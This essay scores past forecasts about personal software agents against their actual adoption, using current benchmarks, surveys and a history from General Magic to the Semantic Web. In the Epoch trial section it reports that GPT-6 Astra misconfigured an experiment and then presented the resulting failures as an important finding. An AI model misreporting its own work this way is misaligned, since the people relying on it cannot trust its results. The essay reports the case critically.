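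Other agents do similar tasks in different ways. Since October 2024, Anthropic has offered a version of Claude that operates a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the pointer and typing. Amazon's rebuilt voice assistant, Alexa+, which began to reach customers in 2025, can book tables and rides through partner companies. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Apple announced in June 2024 that Siri would be able to act inside apps, but postponed the feature in March 2025. Such delays are a good reason to date a product from its release rather than its announcement.

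Such an agent can attempt every request on the 1999 list if it has access to its owner's mail, calendar and browser. That includes the request about Bob's mail and the free 15 minutes.

### How often they succeed

The best-known test of how well agents use computers is OSWorld 2.0, from researchers at the University of Hong Kong, the University of California at San Diego and other institutions. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, took the results as a sign that agents can now work at a computer for hours. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%.

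These scores include partial credit, so they are not success rates. An agent can earn points on a task it never finishes. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without an internet connection. Partial credit is reasonable for comparing models, but it is less useful to someone whose agent finds the right flight and enters the passenger's name correctly, then chooses the wrong day.

Scores also vary greatly with the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 91.5% of the questions on BrowseComp, where the answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. On AutomationBench, a test of workplace automation, it scored 41.4%, more than twice its predecessor's 18.1%. The gap between the two tests suggests that agents are still much better at finding information than at completing jobs that take several steps.

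OpenAI also measured how often agents did harm on computer tasks it chose because they tend to provoke misbehavior. The rate was 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary errands should go wrong less often. But OpenAI designed the test and makes the model that did best on it.

A longer test, ORGWorld, puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they have to follow an organization's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that, of 18 models tested, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 completed fewer than 20%. Results varied so much by model that anyone who tried a weaker agent could reasonably have concluded that agents do not work.

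Epoch AI has the best evidence on dependability, because it judged agents by the standard it applies to its own employees. In an October 2026 round of testing, summarized in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each task had a list of requirements, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

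Epoch would have rejected all of that work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. Finding the error would have required checking the experiment itself, which is most of the work that delegation should save. Yet Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

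Epoch repeated the trial in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the employee standard. Two of the six nevertheless lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Research is harder than most personal errands, and in October the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Epoch's results therefore probably understate how well an agent would sort mail or book a table. They apply more directly to the report on six competitors, where the agent has to decide what matters and the reader can't easily tell if it chose badly.

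### Asking and acting

More than a billion people use AI chatbots, but this is not the number who use agents. In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to a Pew Research Center survey described in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Pew also found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information and about a quarter use them every day. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) put weekly use of language models at 65% of adults in May 2026, up from the half that Ipsos found in March.

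Even the lower figure includes people who had not delegated anything. Among those who told Ipsos they had used Google's Gemini, 47% had seen an AI-written summary above ordinary search results.

Ipsos also asked people who had used AI in the past week how they had ever used it. Three quarters had typed a question or prompt, 48% had used it to search the web, and only 9% had used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Half of adults were in this group, so the 9% amounts to between 4% and 5% of all adults. The true share is probably a little higher, because Ipsos did not ask people who had not used AI that week.

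Agent use may well have grown since March. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of adults who used AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. These figures cover every kind of AI use, but people who use a chatbot daily are the most likely to try its agent.

A June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults, which Rijo covers, found that 8% currently used "agentic AI". The public relations firm behind it, Channel V Media, sells help with appearing in AI answers and so has an interest in a high number. Its email promoting the survey gave 7%. Both figures are below the one in ten required for common use. Because they cover every kind of agent, the share of Americans who have an agent schedule their meetings or book their trips must be lower still, so the table has "not yet" in those rows.

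Buying is the doubtful case. The consultancy EY surveyed people in several countries, and TechIntelPro (2026) reports that 10% had used AI agents for purchases and 11% had let AI handle shopping refills or banking tasks. Taken literally, those answers would put purchasing agents at the threshold of common use in early 2026. But 9% of the same respondents reported traveling in self-driving vehicles or autonomous taxis, which few cities offered. Either the sample had unusually many early adopters or people interpreted the questions broadly. For example, someone who asked a chatbot which headphones to buy might have counted that as using an agent for a purchase. The table therefore gives 2026 only as the earliest possible date.

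People who have an agent mostly use it for tasks other than shopping. EMARKETER reports that productivity, learning and research made up 57% of requests to the agent in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, in its first months. Shopping made up 10%.

Delegation is further along in offices. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found in July that 20% of employed adults had AI doing all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team previously gave to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1%. These workers did not necessarily use an agent, since a chatbot can analyze an uploaded spreadsheet. They had also delegated to people before, so they already knew how to describe the job and check the result.

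Far more people say they would use an agent than do. In the Channel V Media survey, 40% of adults said they would hand over at least one everyday task from a list, five times the share who used agents. But no single task had wide appeal. Restaurant booking was the most popular at 12%, compared with 11% for buying groceries and 5% for buying a car. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) cites an Accenture survey in which only one consumer in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without approval. In November, *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) described European research in which people were comfortable taking advice from AI, but most were not ready to let an agent control their money.

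## The forecasts of the 1990s, scored

In 1995 a panel of experts expected that by 2000 one computer user in four might trust an agent to buy something, though probably not a car or a house. That still hasn't happened. Other forecasts from the decade did much better, and one came true four years early.

The panel answered a Delphi survey, in which an organizer questions experts, usually in several rounds. Peter Janca published it at BIS Strategic Decisions, an American research firm. In 1996 Hermans, who was finishing a degree at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, reported the answers in *Intelligent Software Agents on the Internet* and added his own dates.

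Companies made forecasts too. In January 1994, AT&T announced that its PersonaLink network would open that summer, with agents that handled messages and shopped for their owners (AT&T, 1994). Ovum, a British research firm, forecast how much people would spend on agent software, and Jennings and Wooldridge quoted the figures in *Applying Agent Technology*.

The table below scores 16 forecasts in whole years, except for AT&T's, which had a deadline only about eight months away. Where nothing had arrived by the end of 2026, the ratio is a lower limit. Several arrival dates are estimates, and the sections after the table explain the doubtful ones.

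| Forecast by | Claim | Due | Arrived | Lag ratio | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negroponte, 1989 | A theater of agents replaces the desktop | 1999 | Not yet | At least 3.7 | Wrong so far |
| AT&T, 1994 | Agents that route messages, on sale | Summer 1994 | September 1994 | 1.0 | Right |
| AT&T, 1994 | Agents that find and buy goods, on sale | Summer 1994 | 2025 | Over 40 | Wrong: the shop runs the agent |
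| Ovum, 1994 | Sales of $2.6 billion a year | 2000 | No agreed count | None | – |
| Etzioni and Weld, 1995 | Brokers that choose among search indexes | 1997 | By 1997 | 1.0 or less | Partly right: cost played no part |
| Maes, 1995 | A learning mail agent, on sale | 1997 | 2002 | 3.5 | Partly right: it only caught junk |
| Janca's panel, 1995 | A quarter of users find agents helpful | 1997 | About 2005 | 5.0 | Partly right: under other names |
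| Janca's panel, 1995 | A quarter trust agents to find products | About 2000 | About 2005 | 2.0 | Partly right: the finders also served shops |
| Janca's panel, 1995 | The same quarter let agents buy | 2000 | Not yet | At least 6.2 | – |
| Janca's panel, 1995 | A quarter let agents anticipate needs and buy | 2005 or later | Not yet | At least 3.1 | – |
| Guilfoyle, 1995 | Agents in many consumer products | 2005 | Depends on "agent" | 1, or at least 3.1 | – |
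| Hermans, 1996 | Search as good as a research librarian's | 1998 | 2024 | 14 | Right |
| Hermans, 1996 | Agents that understand any written request, asking if it is unclear | 2000 | 2022 | 6.5 | Right |
| Hermans, 1996 | The same, using the owner's preferences instead of asking | 2005 at the earliest | About 2024 | 3.1 | Right |
| Hermans, 1996 | Agents cause more internet traffic than people | About 2000 | Not yet | At least 7.5 | – |
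| Hermans, 1996 | Large numbers of people use interfaces with human-like characters | About 2001 | 1997 | 0.2 | Right, but unpopular |

The median ratio is about 3.6 across 14 of the 16 forecasts. It excludes Ovum's, which has no ratio, and Guilfoyle's, which has two possible ones. The median can only rise as the open forecasts get older. It is rough because nine of the 16 forecasts come from the panel or from Hermans, who relied on the panel, and a different selection could easily have produced a median of 3 or 5.

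The three forecasts that came true on time or early all concerned software that somebody was already making. AT&T was describing its own product. The University of Washington, where Etzioni and Weld worked, was developing an information broker, and Microsoft was selling a program with cartoon helpers before Hermans made his forecast.

### Two years for mail, two years for search

Maes had a working prototype too, but her two-year forecast for it was still too optimistic. Apple's junk filter took seven years. By the stricter standard of Gmail's Priority Inbox, the wait was fifteen years, or 7.5 times her forecast. An even stricter reading is possible, because the quotation in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database refers to the mail system Maes herself had developed, which neither Apple nor Google was selling.

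Etzioni and Weld also predicted information brokers within two years. By the end of 1995, MetaCrawler, from their own university, was combining results from several search engines. By 1997 SavvySearch, from Colorado State University, was learning which engines suited which queries. Etzioni and Weld had expected brokers to compare prices, but neither system had to, because the engines were free. The forecast was right, but it mattered less than they expected, because a few years later Google was good enough that most people stopped caring which index they searched.

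The same article has two forecasts without dates. The first was that Microsoft Bob, a program in which cartoon characters helped people use a home computer, would die out. Etzioni and Weld thought buyers would reject it as they had rejected talking cars, and Microsoft dropped it in 1996, about a year after its release. The second was that ordinary users would no longer deal with the internet or the Web directly. Etzioni and Weld expected busy executives and people with handheld computers, in particular, to insist on agents. But after smartphones made handheld computers common, their owners tapped and scrolled through the internet themselves for well over a decade.

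One of Janca's respondents took the opposite view of Bob, writing that people loved having a social entity to help them and were already paying extra for the ones in Bob. Hermans quoted the remark to support his forecast that human-like interfaces would become available around 1998 or 1999 and that large numbers of people would start using them around 2001. Microsoft put an animated paper clip into Office in 1997, and millions of people had it on their screens well before Hermans expected. Nwana and Ndumu found it annoying most of the time. Microsoft switched it off by default in the version of Office released in 2001, the year Hermans had expected such characters to catch on. The lag ratio of 0.2 is therefore correct but misleading, since anyone who had invested in animated characters because of the forecast would probably have regretted it.

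Maes had expected agents to appear as living characters but later gave up that part of her forecast. She told Edge, an online magazine, that agents need not look like cute characters and that most of the agents from her laboratory did not.

### What a quarter of users would do

Janca's panel gave both a share and a date for its adoption claims, which is rare among forecasts about agents, but the first claim is still hard to score. The panel predicted that by 1997 about a quarter of people using PCs and workstations would find agents personally helpful and say they were using or had used one. Hermans added that these people might be thinking of simple wizards, the step-by-step helpers in office programs. If wizards count, the forecast probably came true on time. If any program that did an agent's job counts, mail filters reached a quarter of online adults around 2005, which gives the ratio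 of 5 in the table. If people had to say that they used agents, the forecast has not yet come true, since only 8% of American adults said so in June 2026, and the ratio is at least 31 ÷ 2, or 15.5.

The panel forecast that around 2000, one user in four would trust an agent to search the network for products to buy. Price-comparison sites did this job, and perhaps a quarter of online adults were using them by 2005, though this is a rough estimate. The sites differed somewhat from the agents the panel had in mind, because many charged shops for a place in the results and so worked partly for the sellers.

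The panel also suggested that the same people might let their agents make the purchase by 2000, but some respondents were sure that users would never let an agent buy goods for them.

The panel's most ambitious claim was that in "over ten years" a quarter of users would let an agent anticipate what they needed, find suitable products and buy them. This forecast is still open. In the EY survey of early 2026, only 10% of consumers said they had used an agent for a purchase at all, and an agent that works out what its owner needs before being asked has a harder job. Counting from 1995 and allowing exactly ten years, the calculation at the end of 2026 is:

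lag ratio ≥ (2026 − 1995) ÷ (2005 − 1995) = 3.1

The minimum ratio rises by 0.1 every year until a quarter of users buy this way. If that happens in 2030, the final ratio will be 3.5, and if it happens in 2040, it will be 4.5. But "over ten years" may mean more than ten years, in which case the panel set no deadline. Assuming a deadline of fifteen years gives a ratio of at least 2.1, and assuming twenty gives at least about 1.6.

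Oddly, the panel does better here than on the easier claim about purchases by 2000, simply because it allowed twice as long.

The panel also expected that by 1999 or 2000 about 10% of users would regard ease of use, security, privacy, training and the reliability of an agent's reports as solved problems. This forecast was almost certain to come true, because about one in ten people surveyed will agree with nearly any statement. It also fits badly with the respondents' answers about when people would rely on agents for complete security of their personal information. Some told Janca it would take ten to twenty-five years, and others said it would never happen.

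### A student's timetable

Hermans described the dates in his timetable as "rather good guesses than hard facts". His boldest guess was that software as effective as a research librarian would be available in 1998 and in significant use by about 2000. Google started in 1998 and found pages much better than its predecessors did, but a research librarian also works out what somebody needs, consults several sources and judges them. The first product to do something similar was Gemini Deep Research in 2024, 26 years later than Hermans predicted.

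The thesis ends more cautiously. Hermans set out to test the prediction that agents could not yet replace skilled human information specialists, and he concluded that this was more or less correct for the next three to five years, though not for every task. For example, he thought agents would soon be better than people at massive searches because they could work faster and around the clock. His cautious forecast was right, but it is hard to reconcile with the forecast of librarian-quality search in two years, unless searching is a small part of a librarian's job.

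He also gave two dates for agents that could understand a request in ordinary language. In one passage he wrote that the first would be available in 2000, and a page later that they would arrive in 2005 at the earliest. The two passages describe slightly different programs. The earlier one would ask its user what an ambiguous request meant, while the later one would work it out from the user's preferences. ChatGPT could do the first in 2022. It began to remember facts about its users from one conversation to the next in 2024, which is a reasonable date for the second. Both abilities arrived about twenty years after the dates he gave.

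Hermans expected agents to cause more internet traffic than people by around 2000. In some years, security companies have counted more website visits from automated programs than from people. Counting this as a late success would be generous, because most of those programs crawl the web for search engines, copy content or attack websites rather than work for one person. Visits are also a poor measure of traffic, since a single film uses as much capacity as a very large number of web pages.

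He expected strong demand for agents partly because he thought the Web would soon cost money. He thought that safe ways to make very small payments would probably exist within a year and that readers would pay a few cents for each page. He also thought that comparing all the offers would become too complicated for a person, so people would have to hand the job to agents. Instead, advertising paid for most pages. Readers had no prices to compare, so one of the main reasons for having an agent disappeared.

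Hermans's timetable is all the more surprising because he wrote that research and past experience showed demand for a new technology always lags a few years behind its availability. He still expected enough of the open problems, such as security, privacy and common standards, to be under control within five years.

### What Ovum was counting

Jennings and Wooldridge quoted Ovum's forecast as evidence that people considered agents a major advance. Annual sales of agent software would grow from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion in 2000. Another set of Ovum figures, which the analyst Christine Guilfoyle quoted in 1995, adds up to $476 million for 1995 and at least $3.9 billion for 2000. These imply very different rates of growth:

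(2,600 ÷ 37)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 103% a year

(3,900 ÷ 476)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 52% a year

At the first rate, the market doubles every year for six years. The second rate is half as high, but the market ends up larger because it starts much larger. The chart in Jennings and Wooldridge gives total sales of $239 million for 1995, about half of Guilfoyle's figure, although one label on the chart dates that amount to 1996. Both sets of figures cover the United States and Europe, so geography does not explain the gap. Either Ovum changed its estimates or it was counting different products.

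As the chart shows, messaging and information retrieval together make up $1.46 billion of the smaller forecast for sales in 2000, more than half of the total, and business desktop software makes up another $440 million. These are ordinary kinds of software that might or might not contain an agent. Jennings and Wooldridge used "agent" broadly enough to include the TipWizard in Microsoft Excel, which offered advice to people working on a spreadsheet. If all the revenue from any program with such a feature counts, Microsoft's office programs alone passed $2.6 billion well before 2000, though sales were probably tiny if only agents sold as separate products count.

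A year before Ovum's forecast came due, Nwana and Ndumu could not tell who was making money from agents or how anyone would. Most start-ups that sold personal and information agents were still losing money, and many of their products only passed queries on to several search engines. Companies that did have income earned it by using agents to improve some other service. Nwana and Ndumu doubted that a core agent product existed, which they thought made the technology's earnings very difficult to calculate. Ovum's forecast, which gave a precise amount of money but was vague about what people would be buying, therefore has no lag ratio.

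Guilfoyle's own forecast has a similar weakness, because its accuracy depends on what counts as an agent. In 1995 she expected that within ten years agents would affect most new software development and many consumer products would contain them. The TiVo video recorder, on sale from 1999, recorded programs it predicted its owner would like. If that counts as an agent, she was probably right about consumer products. But if an agent has to choose its own steps toward a goal, very few products had one in 2005, and it is doubtful that many do even now.

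### Telescript and PersonaLink

General Magic made the most detailed commercial promises of the decade. Three veterans of Apple's Macintosh team started the company in 1990, and Apple kept a 10% stake, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*. It designed Telescript, a programming language for mobile agents, and software for handheld communicators. In *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994), the company announced that AT&T's PersonaLink would start with messages and news and grow "rapidly" to include travel arrangements and shopping.

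AT&T illustrated the service with a businesswoman whose son was home with the flu. Her agent would page her when he wrote, hold messages from certain people until she returned to the office, and send anything with "contract" in the subject line to the fax machine at her hotel. Another customer's agent would learn his tastes and guide him to special offers in a three-dimensional shopping mall. Eventually it would remind him of his mother's birthday and offer to order her favorite flowers.

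Some reporters were cautious about the timing. In *Just Like Magic?*, Halfhill and Reinhardt (1994) told readers of BYTE magazine that the communications network General Magic and its partners wanted would probably take years. The first communicator, Sony's Magic Link, reached the shops in September 1994 after a two-year delay (Coates and Rachleff, 2007, *General Magic*).

PersonaLink opened on September 28. General Magic (1994) quoted its chief executive, Marc Porat, who called the launch "a significant down payment" on an electronic marketplace. For an introductory price of $9.95 a month, subscribers could set rules for forwarding or discarding messages, send an agent to look up another subscriber's address, and receive programs that installed themselves once the user agreed. Pen-Based Computing's *AT&T PersonaLink Delivers Some Magic* (1994) compared the message rules to those in some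 of the more advanced e-mail systems. The shopping mall, which AT&T had promised for the summer, and agents that would book travel were still only planned. A 1995 BusinessWeek passage in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database said the system would "eventually" do people's shopping.

Etzioni and Weld's article included short notes labeled fact, fiction or forecast. They labeled as fiction the claim that General Magic had intelligent agents roaming the internet. The company had a language for writing such agents, they wrote, but hardly any computers on the internet could run programs in that language.

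The company was far more cautious when it sold shares to the public in February 1995, offering 5.5 million shares at $14, worth $77 million. In its prospectus, which Slater reviewed in Microprocessor Report, it admitted that PersonaLink consisted mainly of e-mail, that sales of the first communicators would not be significant, and that it did not expect a profit until at least 1997. Securities law requires companies to list their risks, but these admissions were unusually specific. Pen-Based Computing's *A Peek at General Magic’s Public Offering* (1995) quotes another, that management expected Microsoft's new online service to be a strong competitor even though it was not going to use mobile agents. General Magic evidently suspected that customers might not care about mobile agents, its main invention.

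By April 1996 PersonaLink was still the only commercial service that used Telescript, and it had attracted little business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T May Unplug PersonaLink Network* (1996). In July AT&T (1996) told subscribers that it was moving from private networks to the internet and would close PersonaLink on August 30, after 23 months of service. In the closing announcement, AT&T said PersonaLink's agents had performed "customized messaging tasks".

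General Magic had hoped to earn license fees from Telescript. In the second quarter of 1996, it took in $375,000 from licenses, compared with about $1.1 million a year earlier (General Magic, 1996). By the end of September its losses since 1990 came to $104.8 million, and it announced staff cuts (General Magic, 1996). It later turned to voice services but never became profitable. Its accumulated losses were about $346 million in early 2002, and it closed that September (General Magic, 2002).

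In a single press release, AT&T promised agents that would handle messages and agents that would buy things, both for the same summer. The first kind arrived almost exactly on time, but the second arrived about three decades late. A reader in January 1994 had little reason to believe one promise more than the other.

General Magic was much better at predicting the device. Bill Atkinson, one of its founders, told Wired in 1994 that people would come to see a communicator as essential, like their glasses, watch and wallet. The remark, which Elon University preserves, describes a smartphone very well. Members of the company's design team later worked on the iPhone and Android.

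### The claim that researchers dropped

By 1999, when Nwana and Ndumu reviewed the field, researchers had made the forecasts easier to fulfill by changing what a personal agent was supposed to do. Nwana and Ndumu called the original idea, which they took from Maes's 1994 article, the strong hypothesis. An agent would watch its user work in a spreadsheet or an operating system, learn how they worked, and suggest shortcuts and better ways to do the job. Nwana and Ndumu thought that nobody had shown this to be possible, even in a demonstration, and that researchers had "quietly dropped" it.

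The weaker hypothesis that replaced it required only that an agent start with a profile of its user and use that profile to do something useful on the Web. Recommendation prototypes had already confirmed this hypothesis. Profiling someone's taste in music is far easier than understanding how that person uses a spreadsheet, and a bad recommendation does little harm.

Nwana and Ndumu thought the strong version faced a dilemma. Automating a simple task hardly justified building a model of the user, while helping with a complicated one required a deep understanding of both the user and the task, which no program had. They also pointed out that an agent that could teach people better ways of working would have to be a good tutor, which software was not.

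The strong version of the claim may be slightly overstated. Maes's mail agent worked as a prototype without trying to teach its user anything, though it was still unclear whether such agents saved people much work.

The change greatly affects the scores. Under the weaker hypothesis, Maes's 1995 forecast was roughly on time, because personal agents were on sale by the late 1990s, when Amazon was recommending books to its customers. But she had been talking about an agent that handled its owner's mail, and people who wanted one in 1999 still had to sort their messages themselves or write their own rules.

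## The forecasts from 2000 to 2022, scored

In 2017, 46% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they used a voice assistant, mostly on their phones. A 2007 forecast that software assistants would be common within ten years would have been right. But most forecasts went much further. People were supposed to have agents that arranged medical appointments, bought things and replaced phone apps. In 2017, they were mainly asking voice assistants for music and the weather.

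The forecasts came in two waves. The first came around 2001, when agent researchers put their hopes in a web that programs could read. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) presented the idea to a general audience, and *Agents and the Semantic Web* (Hendler, 2001) predicted how quickly organizations would adopt it. AgentLink, a European network of agent researchers, published a roadmap in 2003. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* slightly earlier, in 1999, but his forecasts were for 2009 and 2019. The second wave was about voice assistants and chatbots. Most of its dated forecasts came from Gartner, an American research firm. The others scored here came from the consultancy OC&C and from Google.

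| Forecast by | Claim | Due | Arrived | Lag ratio | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Spoken assistants for simple questions and transactions, on sale | 2009 | 2010 | 1.1 | Partly right: a voice without a face |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Assistants are a main way to use information services | 2009 | About 2025 | 2.6 | Partly right: people mostly type |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Assistants routinely carry out transactions | 2009 | Not yet | At least 2.7 | – |
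| Kurzweil, 1999 | People can talk to a computer as they would to a human assistant | 2019 | 2024 | 1.25 | Right |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | The vast majority of transactions include a simulated person | 2019 | Not yet | At least 1.35 | – |
| Berners-Lee and colleagues, 2001 | Agents arrange medical appointments | "Near future" | 2025 at the earliest | None | Wrong: agents use pages made for people |
| Hendler, 2001 | Virtually every organization wants its pages linked to ontologies | "Next few years" | Not yet | None | Partly right: search companies run the main vocabulary |
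| AgentLink, 2003 | Agents from different makers work together in open systems | About 2009 | 2025 at the earliest | At least 3.7 | – |
| Gartner, 2014 | Phone assistants make $2 billion of purchases a year on their own | 2016 | 2025 at the earliest | At least 5.5 | – |
| Gartner, 2015 | Agents help with 40% of what people do on their phones | 2020 | Not yet | At least 2.2 | – |
| Gartner, 2016 | The average person has more conversations with bots than with a spouse | 2020 | Not yet | At least 2.5 | – |
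| Gartner, 2016 | 30% of web browsing sessions happen without a screen | 2020 | Not yet | At least 2.5 | – |
| OC&C, 2018 | Voice shopping reaches $40 billion a year | 2022 | Not yet | At least 2.0 | – |
| Google, 2018 | Trials of an assistant that makes bookings by telephone | Summer 2018 | Summer 2018 | 1.0 | Partly right: people made some of the calls |

The median ratio for the 12 forecasts with dates is at least 2.3, compared with about 3.6 for the 1990s. The later forecasters were probably no better, because eight of the 12 ratios are lower limits that have had less time to grow. For example, a forecast made in 2016 for 2020 could not have a ratio above 2.5 by the end of 2026, however wrong it was. It is fairer to compare how many forecasts came true on time or early. Three of the 14 forecasts with ratios from the 1990s did, but only one of these 12 did, and that was Google's forecast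 about its own trials, made a few months ahead.

### An appointment for Lucy's mother

Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and his two co-authors began with an example of a family errand. Lucy is at the doctor's office with her mother, who needs a series of physical therapy sessions. Lucy uses a handheld browser to have her agent arrange them. The agent gets the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent and looks for highly rated providers that are in the mother's insurance plan and within 20 miles of her home. It then compares their open appointments with the schedules of Lucy and her brother Pete, who will share the driving.

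Pete dislikes the first plan because he would have to drive back across town in rush hour, so he tells his own agent to search again with stricter preferences. The second plan is better, although he has to move a couple of less important appointments. The insurer also doesn't list the new clinic as a physical therapy provider, but the agent has confirmed its status elsewhere.

All of this depended on publishers labeling their data. A publisher would break each fact into a triple, which resembles the subject, verb and object of a short sentence, such as "Dr. Hartman", "works at", "this clinic". Each part would have its own identifier, so that two programs could check whether their data referred to the same thing. Berners-Lee and colleagues show what can go wrong without identifiers, using the example of a business that hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers. The business gives the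 clowns billing addresses, many of which are post office boxes, so some of the clowns go to post offices instead of to the customers.

Ontologies would connect terms from different databases, for example by stating that "zip code" in one was equivalent to "postal code" in another. They could also contain rules that let a program work out unstated facts, such as that an address in Ithaca must be in New York State. Services would advertise in directories like the Yellow Pages, where Lucy's agent could find one that checked insurance plans. If an answer looked odd, her computer could request a proof, meaning the chain of reasoning behind it, and check each step. Digital signatures would show where the facts came from.

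The agents were not supposed to need very advanced artificial intelligence for this errand, because people would already have put the meaning into the pages. The clinic's office manager, who had never taken a computer science course, would add it with off-the-shelf software.

"The Semantic Web" gives no date for the errand. It predicts only "significant new functionality" at some vague point "in the near future". OpenAI's Operator, released in 2025, was the first product that could attempt the whole errand on ordinary websites. It had no doctor's agent to consult and was far from dependable, so 2025 is a generous arrival date. The lag ratio is at least 4.8 if "near future" meant five years, at least 2.4 if it meant ten, and at least 1.2 if it meant twenty.

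Hendler was more specific about timing in his own article. He had heard a speaker say that agents doing complex things for their users across the web were a "science fiction vision" and far off. Hendler agreed that the infrastructure was missing but otherwise thought the speaker "far too pessimistic". He predicted that within a few years virtually every company, university, government agency and interest group would want its web resources linked to ontologies. He expected agent-based computing then to become a primary means of computation in the "not-so-distant future".

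He also warned that labeling could stall, because people would not label their pages until they saw some benefit, and nobody would build the tools to show it until there were labeled pages. He proposed making the labels a by-product of ordinary work. Someone who put a picture of a cow into a slide show, for example, would get the label for "cow" along with the picture. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was paying researchers to write tools and label enough pages to get started.

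Labels spread, but slowly. The Web Data Commons project, which looks for them in a very large sample of web pages, found them on about 6% of domains in 2012 and roughly 42% in 2022. That is still well short of "virtually every" organization after two decades. If "a few years" meant five, the ratio is at least 5.

Most of the labels use schema.org, a vocabulary that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo introduced in 2011 so that their search results could show things like prices, ratings and opening hours. Hendler had expected something much more anarchic, with web users building many small ontologies and linking them together. He had also said that site owners would need a visible benefit from labeling, and they got one, but it came from search engines rather than personal agents.

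He was closer to the truth about how much an agent should decide. He thought it should offer its owner several choices, as a human travel agent does. In his example, a fishing captain who needs a satellite photo of a storm can take a picture from the web, which may be out of date, or ask the Coast Guard to fly over. Agents in 2026 often do much the same, stopping to ask the user before a consequential decision.

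### "Where are all the agents?"

Hendler, who had earlier been optimistic about agents, observed in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* (2007) that there had been plenty of research and talk but few real-world implementations.

In March 2007 the software developer Ladd (2007) had tried to answer him in *I'm Squinting… But No Agents So Far*. Ladd wanted an agent to book a dentist appointment every six months, fit it to both calendars and move it if something important came up. Another adult would get the gist of this at once and perhaps ask a question or two, but a program would need every missing detail. It would also have to find the dentist's agent, and the two agents would need to have agreed on a common ontology for scheduling. Ladd thought real life was too vague and messy to express in a language that a program could process.

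Ladd also did not accept that a program is an agent if it only repeats a Google search and reports anything new. He called that a "cron job", a programmer's term for a task that a computer runs on a schedule.

McBurney and Luck, who had both helped write AgentLink's roadmap, replied to Hendler in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!* (2007) that agent technologies were pervasive, not missing. The journal printed other readers' answers as *The Challenge of Finding Intelligent Agents* (2007), and Hendler commented on the responses in *Agents Redux* (2007).

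Both sides were probably right, because they were looking for different things. By then some companies used agent techniques, for example to plan the routes of oil tankers and trucks. Each ship or truck might have its own program that bargained with the others for cargo. But each system belonged to one company and couldn't handle personal errands such as booking a dentist appointment. If "agent" means software that an ordinary person can put to work, Hendler had the stronger case.

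AgentLink's roadmap anticipated part of this problem. In 2003, cooperating agents usually came from a single team, which could make sure they understood one another. The roadmap predicted that systems would open up in stages. From about 2009, agents from different makers would be able to join systems that covered many kinds of business and learn the local rules as they went.

*Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* (Dignum and Dignum, 2020) reports that developers still designed nearly all the agents in a system from scratch to fit it, and that work on agents that could decide how and when to join a system had never got past proofs of concept. The earliest the AgentLink forecast could count as fulfilled is 2025, when Google published a protocol that lets agents from different companies pass tasks to each other, and a protocol alone may not be enough.

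The two researchers, at Umeå University in Sweden, had worked on agents for more than 25 years, so their overall verdict was painful to reach. They wrote that agents had "not delivered on their promise" in electronic commerce, web services, educational games and social simulation, and that very few real applications were available. The first of their two main explanations was that no agent platform was ready for outsiders to use, whereas anyone could download deep learning software and start solving problems.

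The second was that agent theory left out essential features of the problems. Many researchers built agents from beliefs, desires and intentions, and let them deliberate about which plan to follow. Neither the theories nor the standard platforms covered how to move a body, which video game characters have to do. The approach had seemed ideal for these characters because they need consistent goals.

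Dignum and Dignum advised their colleagues not to take up machine learning just because it was popular. They thought it was particularly successful at classification, but gave the example of an 87-year-old with heart problems deciding whether to start chemotherapy. They argued that a system could help only by talking to the patient and the patient's partner about what mattered to them, and that agents were a better framework for that. Their account of the past was convincing, but their advice was soon outdated. Two and a half years later, ChatGPT, a product of machine learning, could hold that kind of conversation, whatever the quality of its medical advice.

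### Kurzweil's waitress

Kurzweil's forecasts are easier to score than most because he tied them to specific years. He also made both a bold and a cautious version of the same forecast about assistants.

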